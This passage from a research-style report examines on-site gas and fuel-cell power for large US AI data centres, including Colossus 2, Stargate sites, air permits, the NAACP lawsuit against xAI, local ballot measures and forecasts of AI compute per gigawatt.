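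Colossus 2 took the same approach on a larger scale. Its data centre is in Memphis, and its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite images, company filings and the number of cooling units to reconstruct how the site grew. Workers began clearing the land in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June. By early December it had reached 1,246 MW and overtaken New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre, according to the Russian article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее* (2026).

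Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reported that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 Megapacks and 89 turbines, the turbines totalling about 2.5 GW. Many of the turbines are temporary. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an agreement with Mississippi regulators to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027. The state has approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, but opponents are challenging the permit.

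The grid is now replacing part of what the temporary turbines supply. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility for the region, connected Colossus 2 at the end of November. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the connection would provide "almost a gigawatt". TVA did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026).

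If Musk is right, the site will have about 2.2 GW once the temporary turbines are removed. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this could support about 1.6 GW of IT power, but only with every turbine running. Epoch AI's projection for early 2027 is similar, at 1,531 MW. Musk has said that the site's power would roughly double within 30 days, to about 2.5 GW. If he meant IT power, the site would need about 3.5 GW in total, which is everything the 89 turbines and the grid could supply, with no spares. It could not sustain that output after July without a bigger grid connection or new permits. Batteries would not make up the shortfall, since they have to recharge.

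Crusoe, which is building the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, finished a 360 MW on-site plant in January 2026. The plant has five aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova and five Titan 350 turbines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. The campus has an estimated 824 MW of IT power, so the grid presumably supplies most of its electricity. The turbines let large training runs begin before the full grid connection was ready. They can serve as backup afterwards, so the site does not need the usual diesel generators. By June 2025, Crusoe had ordered 29 of the GE Vernova turbines, nearly 1 GW in total, for Abilene and possibly other sites.

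Bridge power can last for years. In Sterling, Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a data centre entirely on eight gas turbines made by Solar Turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for many years (Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*). Meta plans to run its data centre in El Paso, Texas, off the grid for the first five years, using 813 small generators with a combined capacity of 366 MW.

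### Long-term plants at Socrates and Frontier

Some developers are building plants that could supply a site indefinitely. Meta's two Socrates plants in New Albany, Ohio, are each meant to deliver 200 MW without a grid connection. The pipeline company Williams is building them, and Thomas expected both to be in service by the third quarter of 2026. Pandey and colleagues list the equipment at Socrates South:

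| Machine | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 250 turbine | 3 | 23 MW | 69 MW |
| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 9 | 16.5 MW | 149 MW |
| Siemens SGT-400 turbine | 3 | 14.3 MW | 43 MW |
| Caterpillar 3520 engine | 15 | 3.1 MW | 47 MW |
| Total | 30 | | 307 MW |

The turbines alone could produce about 260 MW. If one Titan 250 were under maintenance and another failed, the rest could still supply 214 MW, but industrial turbines take about 20 minutes to start from cold. The engines start much faster and can replace two of the largest turbines. In theory this makes the plant reliable, but four types of machine need four sets of spare parts and maintenance schedules. Williams probably accepted that because these were the machines it could get in time.

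Williams is also building a 350 MW plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, with batteries that can deliver 339 MW for two hours. The batteries could therefore power almost the whole site while operators restarted the plant if it failed. The site is close to a large substation, so Meta may connect it to the grid later.

At Stargate Frontier, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid is installing about 620 Jenbacher engines in ten blocks. They have a combined capacity of 2.58 GW, for 1.4 GW of IT power. An earlier plan had 2.3 GW, 64% more than the IT power. Cooling and electrical losses in the Texas heat raise the load to 1.4 to 1.5 times the IT power, so that plan had 10 to 17% more capacity than its load, to allow for spare engines. The 26-engine plant needed 43% more, but with hundreds of engines, the share broken down at any time varies less, so a smaller share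 of spares is enough.

If each engine needs a service every 2,000 running hours, crews at Frontier would have to service about 50 engines a week when the whole fleet is running. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that the campus was about to start operating, while Thomas expected most of the power to arrive in 2027. No engine plant of this size has run long enough to show whether the maintenance is manageable.

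### Money, switchgear and workers

A developer can apply for a grid connection with a fairly small deposit, but an on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At Frontier's original ratio of generating capacity to IT power, that is roughly $3,000 per kilowatt of generating capacity, well above the prices of engines and small turbines in the equipment table. The $5 billion probably includes batteries and other electrical equipment, and prices have risen since 2025.

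Developers often struggle to raise this money. Lenders want a customer with a long contract, the customer wants a believable completion date, and the developer cannot give a date until it has paid deposits on the equipment. xAI avoided the problem by building its own plant. Others use companies such as VoltaGrid, which own and run the generators and sell the electricity under long-term contracts. If the data centre and the power plant have separate contracts, the customer may have to pay for whichever is finished first while waiting for the other.

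The transformers and medium-voltage switchgear that connect the generators to the data centre can also arrive late, because data centre builders need the same equipment for their own electrical systems. Skilled workers are another limit. At the peak of construction, a large combined-cycle plant needs about one worker for every two megawatts. These include boilermakers, of whom the United States has only about 10,200. Engine plants do not need boilermakers, but they compete with the data centre for electricians. Moving part of the assembly into factories can cut the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%.

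### What six months is worth

Estimates of what a gigawatt of AI computing earns differ about tenfold, largely because they cover different businesses. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated that renting out AI computers brings in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. That range is supported by a September 2025 contract in which Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt a year.

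In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues wrote that selling access to a leading AI model could bring its owner $100 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year. This assumes customers pay for the output of the whole gigawatt. AI companies also use chips for research, training and free users, so their average revenue per gigawatt is lower, and $100 billion is best treated as an upper limit.

Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid, a difference of $5 to $75 per MWh. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 would use at most 12.3 TWh a year. At that level of use, on-site power would add between $61 million and $920 million to its yearly costs.

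| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Revenue from starting six months earlier | Days of revenue that pay for a year of the most expensive on-site power |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (renting out computers, low estimate) | $5 billion | 34 |
| $12 billion (renting out computers, high estimate) | $6 billion | 28 |
| $100 billion (selling access to a leading model) | $50 billion | 3 to 4 |

Even at the lowest estimate, six months of revenue would cover the plant's $5 billion cost. However, revenue overstates the loss from a delay if the company can postpone buying chips until the power is ready. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $3.8 billion every six months, and grid electricity would add about $0.6 billion. After these costs, a company that rents out computers would earn about $0.65 billion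 to $1.65 billion from starting six months earlier, before other costs. The most expensive on-site power would add up to $0.46 billion over those six months.

On these figures, expensive on-site power pays for itself as a bridge of several months but might not if the company kept using it for years. The case is stronger for a company that already has the chips, because it loses nearly all the revenue while they sit idle. It is also stronger because a grid connection usually takes years longer than an on-site plant, not six months. A company that sells access to its own model has so much more revenue at stake that the price of electricity barely matters.

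### Planned and operating capacity

Cleanview's counts show how quickly plans have grown and how few of the plants exist. In February 2026, Thomas counted 46 US data centres planning on-site power, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. By mid-2026 the count was 59 sites and almost 90 GW:

| Status in mid-2026 | Sites | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 37% |
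| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2% |

The two Colossus sites accounted for 1,498 MW of the operating capacity, Abilene for 360 MW and Vantage's Virginia plant for 132 MW. The construction figure is small partly because developers often start building the data centre before the power plant. Thomas also counted about 7.8 GW of on-site power planned for 2027 at data centres where construction was under way or equipment was on order, even if the generators had not arrived.

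By 21 October the announced total had passed 100 GW, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. Operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which implies a little under 4 GW, already more than the 2.8 to 3.2 GW Cleanview had expected by the end of the year. Temporary turbines at Colossus 2 probably account for much of that increase, and many of them have to be removed by July. Capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, to perhaps 4.4 GW.

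Amazon has confirmed plans, which Cleanview first reported, for a 7.65 GW gas plant in west Texas that would be about twice as large as all the on-site capacity now operating. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Orders are better evidence of what will be built than announcements are, because buyers have paid deposits. But Holbrook and colleagues also describe buyers who ordered turbines without a site, and a growing trade in delivery slots from failed projects. A developer with a site and firm orders still needs an air permit and enough gas to run the turbines.

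## Permits, pipelines and local opposition

A developer that builds its own power plant can avoid the grid queue, but it still needs an air permit, a gas supply and usually the consent of local officials. States and cities make most of these decisions, so approval for similar plants can take weeks in one place and more than a year in another.

### How an air permit works

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution. State agencies run most of this process, called New Source Review, under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve. The main pollutants from a gas plant are NOx (which helps form smog), carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde (a carcinogen).

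Regulators usually count what a plant could emit if it ran at full output all year, unless its permit limits its hours. Sites that could emit more than 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx need a permit under the Clean Air Act, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. For most simple-cycle plants, the threshold for the strictest review before construction is 250 tons a year where the air meets federal standards, and it can be much lower where the air is worse.

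A 50 MW turbine like ProEnergy's might emit about 200 tons of NOx a year if it ran all year with only water injection to control NOx. A catalyst would cut that to about 20 tons, so a site could run five such turbines before it reached 100 tons. A 1 GW plant would need about 20 of them and would emit around 400 tons a year even with catalysts.

In areas that meet federal air quality standards, a major plant must use the best available pollution controls. Elsewhere, its developer must also secure offsets, which are emission cuts from other polluters. The permitting agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments before it decides. For major plants in areas that meet the standards, federal law gives the agency a year from receiving a complete application, but preparing the application and defending the permit in court can take much longer. Homer City got its air permit about seven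 months after its developers announced the gas plant, and opponents are still challenging the permit. Smaller plants need only a state permit, which can take weeks or months, so developers have a reason to add controls or accept limits that keep their plants below the thresholds for major plants.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The EPA has tried to speed up permits for data centres and their power plants. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) describes most of the changes below. Their status is given as of October 2026.

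| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A company may put up a building's shell before it has an air permit | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Owners can restart an idle plant without a new permit unless they make major modifications | Policy |
| January 2026 | Lighter emission standards for turbines that stay at one site for up to 24 months | Final |
| May 2026 | Companies may build foundations, concrete pads and utility connections before they have a permit | Proposed |
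| July 2026 | Developers can get a permit in areas with poor air before securing offsets, but cannot run the plant until they have them | Guidance |
| July 2026 | States get more freedom to decide how to consult the public on smaller permits | Proposed |
| July 2026 | The Acid Rain Program does not apply to plants with no grid connection | Guidance |
| September 2026 | Opponents usually cannot reopen a construction permit when the plant applies for its operating permit | Final |

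The May proposal could save the most time, because a developer could prepare the site while the agency reviewed its application. National Law Review's *Environmental Protection Agency Proposes Flexibility for Pre-Permit Construction Under Clean Air Act* (2026) warns that companies would do this at their own risk, since the agency could still refuse the permit or demand a different design. Some states would have to change their rules first.

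The Acid Rain Program guidance that EPA (2026) announced probably saves less, because the programme mainly limits sulphur dioxide and pipeline gas contains very little sulphur. The exemption mostly spares off-grid plants monitoring and paperwork. A bridge plant that later connects to the grid would presumably lose it.

These changes don't alter the pollution limits, but they affect how much the public learns about a project and how easily people can object (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*). In June 2026 the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also ruled out nationwide environmental standards for data centres. Mondaq's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation To States And Communities* (2026) predicts that developers will face differing state rules and more citizen lawsuits as a result.

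### Turbines on trailers

Federal law treats mobile engines, such as those in construction machinery, differently from stationary power plants. Manufacturers must meet emission standards for mobile engines, and the owner usually needs no permit for each site. Some state and local regulators have applied similar reasoning to gas turbines on trailers. The county that includes Memphis exempted temporary equipment for up to 364 days, and Mississippi allowed trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to 12 months without a permit.

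The EPA's January 2026 rule created a category for temporary turbines that burn less than 850 million British thermal units of gas an hour, enough for roughly 90 MW of output. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality* (2026), owners can comply mainly by keeping the manufacturer's certificates, and the category also brings relief from some permitting. However, the EPA said in the same month that even temporary turbines need permits if they exceed the emission thresholds. It warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all", as Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* reported. The agency has since said it may treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment after all.

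### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started running turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 without applying for a permit, relying on the 364-day exemption. It later applied for 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, said there were as many as 35 on the site, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue in June 2025. xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15.

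The company used trailer-mounted turbines again for Colossus 2, placing them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the machines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on its trailer. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's lawsuit. The number had reached 69 by the end of July.

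Reuters used manufacturers' data to estimate the emissions of 30 Southaven turbines, assuming they ran all year at 80% of capacity. Together they could emit nearly 2,500 tons of NOx, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year. That is about 83 tons of NOx per turbine on average, so two typical turbines would exceed the 100-ton threshold. The NAACP says the whole site could emit more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year.

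These figures are for potential emissions. In November 2026, researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that actual NOx emissions had averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates (Myers, 2026, *Study*). The comparison suggests that the temporary turbines were far dirtier than the plant due to replace them. It doesn't prove that xAI broke the permit, because the permit covers the permanent turbines and much of the pollution probably came from the temporary ones.

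Many people living near the plant already have lung disease. Estimated asthma rates were above the county average in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles. These estimates show that residents are vulnerable, but not whether the turbines have made anyone ill. People on the Tennessee side have no say in Mississippi's permits. About 94% of those within five miles of the plant are Black, compared with 52% in the county as a whole.

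Mississippi approved xAI's 41 permanent turbines on 10 March 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing. Opponents complained that the hearing was on an election day and almost three hours from the affected neighbourhoods, according to EFE's *Misisipi aprueba una planta de energía de xAI de Elon Musk*.

The NAACP sued in April to stop xAI from running the temporary turbines without permits. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the military relies on xAI's models, including in operations involving Iran. Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that the court did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

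On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether xAI broke the law, but it badly weakens the company's main defence. When she let the case proceed, Brown had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines during the litigation.

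Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). SpaceX had shut down 11 temporary turbines by the end of August and has agreed to remove all 69 by July 2027. Because the permanent turbines are late, the state has let some of the temporary ones run five months past the 12-month limit, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

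The temporary turbines had been on the site for more than a year before a judge rejected the exemption, and the new grid connection has since made xAI less dependent on them. Even if the NAACP wins, xAI will already have gained most of the benefit of starting early. A developer copying xAI's approach now would take a bigger legal risk, especially in a state with a plan like Mississippi's.

### The pipeline for Project Jupiter

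Project Jupiter, the campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, is waiting for a gas pipeline less than 18 miles long. The original plan was to use gas turbines, with diesel generators as backup. Oracle (2026) announced in April that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells would replace both, cutting NOx emissions by about 92% and using almost no water. Thomas attributes the change partly to local opposition. Ceballos (2026) reports in *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* that protesters still gathered outside the state environment department in August to oppose the project's air permit.

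Fuel cells also need gas, and at 49 to 57% efficiency the plant would use roughly 350 to 400 million cubic feet a day at full output. The pipeline company Energy Transfer planned to deliver the gas through a $60 million line, but New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, has twice refused to let the line cross state trust land. She said the pipeline would place "extreme" burdens on the state's natural resources. In August the company delayed the pipeline's expected start from that month to February 2027, according to Source NM's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

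In October, Oracle was considering bringing gas in by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). It already does this at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline*). If pipeline gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, trucking would add about $700 million a year for each gigawatt, or 6 to 7% of the revenue from renting out a gigawatt of AI computers. Oracle could afford that, but a large trailer holds only about half a million cubic feet of compressed gas. The full plant would need at least 700 deliveries a day, so trucks could realistically supply only the first buildings.

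ServerNews reported in July that SemiAnalysis thought gas supply problems could delay the project by one or two years. Oracle said in August that the project was on schedule. Energy Transfer also plans a pipeline of more than 500 miles from Texas to Phoenix, which may eventually help by providing a second route. A branch of it would run 50 feet from the delayed line.

### The unpermitted engines at Vineland

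In Vineland, New Jersey, the French company DataOne is building a 300 MW data centre for Nebius, which will use it to supply Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract. Seven of the contract's nine stages depended on an on-site gas plant starting in 2026. DataOne first planned to install 32 large gas engines but switched to fuel cells after trouble getting an air permit. In August the city ordered DataOne to stop work on the fuel cells and a gas storage tank because the company had started without approval.

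State inspectors visited DataOne's data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, on 29 July and found gas engines that had not been there the previous December. Later thermal drone images showed dozens running, according to Simon (2026), in *New Jersey's largest data center accused of ‘violating federal law’*. In September the state fined DataOne $1.07 million for installing and running 62 engines of 1,982 kW each, about 123 MW in total, without permits. New Jersey requires a permit for any generator of 37 kW or more, and the state also ordered DataOne to get permits or shut the engines down, according to CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine* (2026). The company disputes the finding but said it would apply for permits. It called the engines temporary until its fuel cells are running, and says it now has the approvals it needs for the fuel cells, according to WHYY's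 *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026).

The fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. If the engines supported 80 MW of computing at the contract's price, that computing would bring in $1.07 million in about ten hours. The order to shut down if permits do not arrive could cost far more.

### Why five states hold 83% of planned capacity

Thomas found that five states account for 83% of planned on-site capacity, or about 75 of 90 GW. The leading states tend to have plenty of gas nearby and rules that allow quick construction. Gas supply alone does not explain the pattern, since Pennsylvania, at the centre of the country's largest gas-producing region, had only two projects.

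| State | What helps developers | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gas from the Permian Basin, many pipelines, permissive regulation | The next governor's promised halt to approvals |
| Ohio | Gas from the Utica Shale, 45-day approval for on-site plants | Local limits on data centres |
| New Mexico | $165 billion in county bonds for Project Jupiter, exemption from renewable energy rules | Refusal of access to state land |
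| New Jersey | City support and tax relief at Vineland | Permits for even small generators, large fines |

Ohio's 45-day process, created in 2025, requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials. Plants still need an air permit, and some large ones still go through the state's siting board. Ohio developers have a strong reason to avoid the grid, because AEP Ohio's tariff requires them to pay for most of the power they reserve. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month state review by building in existing industrial parks.

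Texas may become less welcoming to data centres. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to "prohibit all approvals for data center construction until a law is passed" to protect residents, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026), though it is unclear how much a governor could stop without the legislature. SpaceX has applied to build 35 turbines totalling 748 MW for a data centre at Starbase, its launch site in south Texas, and the city is due to consider a development agreement on 9 December.

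### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they include different measures. Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions, the most of any state, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

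The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 MW. A 1 GW campus needs 40 times as much, so for the biggest AI companies the cap is effectively a ban. Other measures paused approvals for a fixed period, such as 180 days. Few were outright permanent bans. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

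Across all the ballot measures, 77% of voters chose restrictions on data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That share probably overstates national opposition, because more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions in places where opponents had already organised. But national surveys show majorities against local construction, including 75% in an August poll by the news site Heatmap.

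Local bans seem to have little immediate effect on the supply of data centres. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to open by 2027. The bans matter more for sites that companies have not yet chosen, though developers can still move to another town.

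### Bills, air and noise

The evidence that data centres raise bills is strongest where the grid is short of capacity. The rise in PJM's capacity price between 2024/25 and 2028/29 would add about $27 a month to the bill of a home that uses 3 kW in the grid's tightest hours, if its utility passed on the full cost. Data centres caused only part of that rise, because plant closures and stricter accreditation also pushed the price up. New power lines and plants can add to bills too. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that the utility Entergy has backed away from promises that its Louisiana customers would not pay for the infrastructure serving Meta's data centre there.

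Off-grid plants avoid most of these costs but put the pollution close to the data centre. Fuel cells sharply reduce NOx emissions, but the Vineland plant would still emit an estimated 2 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center accused of operating natural gas generators without permit*.

The evidence on noise comes mainly from residents. People near the Southaven turbines describe bursts like jet engines at all hours, and some Vineland residents have filed a class-action lawsuit over a metallic whine. Cleanview reports that people in Sterling, Virginia, live within a few hundred feet of the eight turbines that power Vantage's data centre. The accounts from the three sites are consistent, but without published sound measurements it is hard to compare them or judge how much quieter a different machine would be.

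## Turning gigawatts into a forecast of AI compute

Grid connections, generators and permits determine how many gigawatts data centres can draw, and when. The amount of computing that power supports depends on the chips, the cooling and how fully the operator uses both. Researchers call this computing "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

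### From one gigawatt to a training run

Four quantities turn a power supply into a rate of computing:

compute per second = (facility power ÷ overhead) × peak performance per watt × share of peak performance in use

Multiplying the result by the length of a training run in seconds gives the run's total compute.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives power and performance figures for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's peak AI computing capacity in mid-2026, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The rack draws 132 kW and performs up to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2.7 trillion operations a second per watt. Other computing equipment adds 10% to the power, and Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.35.

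| Step for a 1 GW site | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power that reaches the racks | 1,000 MW ÷ (1.10 × 1.35) | 673 MW |
| Number of racks | 673 MW ÷ 132 kW | 5,100, with 367,000 GPUs |
| Peak rate | 5,100 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10²¹ operations a second |
| Useful rate at 30% of peak | 1.8 × 10²¹ × 0.30 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Compute in 100 days | 5.5 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds | 4.8 × 10²⁷ operations |

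The largest training run of publicly known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 1 GW site could complete a run nearly ten times as large in 100 days.

The 30% figure is typical of large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. Well-documented runs range from 17% to 55%, which would put the total between 2.7 × 10²⁷ and 8.7 × 10²⁷ operations. Cooling matters less, since the site could hold 12.5% more racks with a PUE of 1.2. Power cuts matter least. A site that gives up 0.5% of its energy to help the grid loses about 0.5% of its compute.

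To compare sites with different chips, analysts use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would have the same peak speed. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and 1 GW of GB200 racks equals about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents when its power capacity was about 1.1 GW. That is about 640,000 per gigawatt, so the choice of chip can raise a site's compute by almost half for the same power.

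OpenAI is the only leading AI company that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in gigawatts. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its compute roughly quadrupled, so compute per gigawatt rose by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion assumes OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix in each year, so the 30% figure is not an independent measurement of efficiency.

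### How fast chips get more efficient

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, gives two estimates of how fast chips' performance per watt improves. It rose about 40% a year (confidence interval 30 to 60%) among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and 26% a year among a broader set of GPUs from 2010 to 2023. The broader set gives a statistically stronger estimate, but the nine AI chips are closer to what AI companies buy.

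Recent chips leave it unclear how fast efficiency is improving. Nvidia's B200 came two years after the H100 and is about 62% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation chip is 67% more efficient than the fifth, which came out little more than a year earlier.

Lower precision can add to these gains. Most recent models used 16-bit numbers in training, and switching to 8-bit numbers would in theory double the operations per watt. Spread over five years, this would raise a 33% yearly improvement to 52%. But developers can switch only once, and lower precision may harm training. The 1 GW example above already uses 8-bit figures, so a forecast that starts from it should not count the gain again.

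Efficiency can improve much faster for particular jobs. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long documents. Measured this way, the world's installed capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while its peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On the index, one Nvidia GB300 chip equals eight of the older H200s. The index is modelled, though, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

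Epoch AI expects the move from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for the same move. Nvidia sells the product and chose the test, so 30 is best read as a favourable case. The 40% trend is a better guide than either number for forecasting FLOP, because it tracks operations per watt, the quantity in the formula.

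Rising chip efficiency also makes up for part of a delay in getting power. If a site opens a year late, its owner can fill it with chips that do about 1.4 times as much work per watt as those available a year earlier. An owner who replaced every chip after four years would get about 3.8 times the compute from the same grid connection, though the new chips would cost far more than the electricity.

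### Combining power growth with efficiency

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that US data centre capacity will go "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These appear to be yearly additions, since the figures have plus signs. They also forecast that the market for on-site power equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029, which would be implausible if the whole country added only 84 GW over several years.

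A fourfold rise in four years means growing about 1.41 times a year. If performance per watt also improves 1.4 times a year, the compute added each year grows about 1.98 times (1.41 × 1.4). In the table, only the first and last power figures come from SemiAnalysis, and the others assume steady growth between them.

| Year | Power added | Performance per watt (2026 = 1) | Compute added (2026 = 1) |
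|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21 GW | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 30 GW | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 42 GW | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2029 | 59 GW | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| 2030 | 84 GW | 3.8 | 15.4 |

The 2030 figure would be about 10 instead of 15 if efficiency improved by 26% a year, and about 21 if it improved by 52%. The power forecast covers every kind of data centre, so AI compute could grow somewhat faster than the table shows if AI takes a rising share of that power, but it would grow more slowly if chips ran short. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Patel, argued that chipmaking tools rather than US power will be the main limit by 2030.

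Sales of AI chips have grown faster than this. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI's figure covers past sales worldwide, whereas SemiAnalysis's is a forecast for one country. The sales figure also includes chips that have not yet been installed.

If yearly chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year instead of roughly doubling, they would multiply by 39 over four years, compared with 15 in the table. With efficiency improving 40% a year, power additions would have to grow about 1.8 times a year to match. The United States would have to add more than 210 GW in 2030 alone to keep its present share of the chips. More likely, growth in chip sales will slow or other countries will take a larger share. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing already, but they are not statistically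 significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin chips.

### Why forecasts of power demand differ

Forecasters start from four kinds of evidence: equipment sales, requests to utilities, lists of construction projects and past trends.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory, start from expected purchases of computing equipment. They multiply the number of devices by the electricity each one uses in a year, then simulate the cooling for different building types and locations. Their central estimate for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the country's electricity (range 9.5 to 15.3%), compared with 192 TWh in 2024. The 2030 estimate is an average of 74 GW, or about 148 GW of requested capacity if data centres still use half of what they request.

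Shipment data are reliable for a year or two, while manufacturers have orders in hand, but forecasts for later years depend on assumptions about demand. The IEA also relies on near-term server shipments, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. In 2025 it projected that data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, and it also modelled faster AI adoption, higher efficiency and tighter energy supply (IEA's *Energy demand from AI*).

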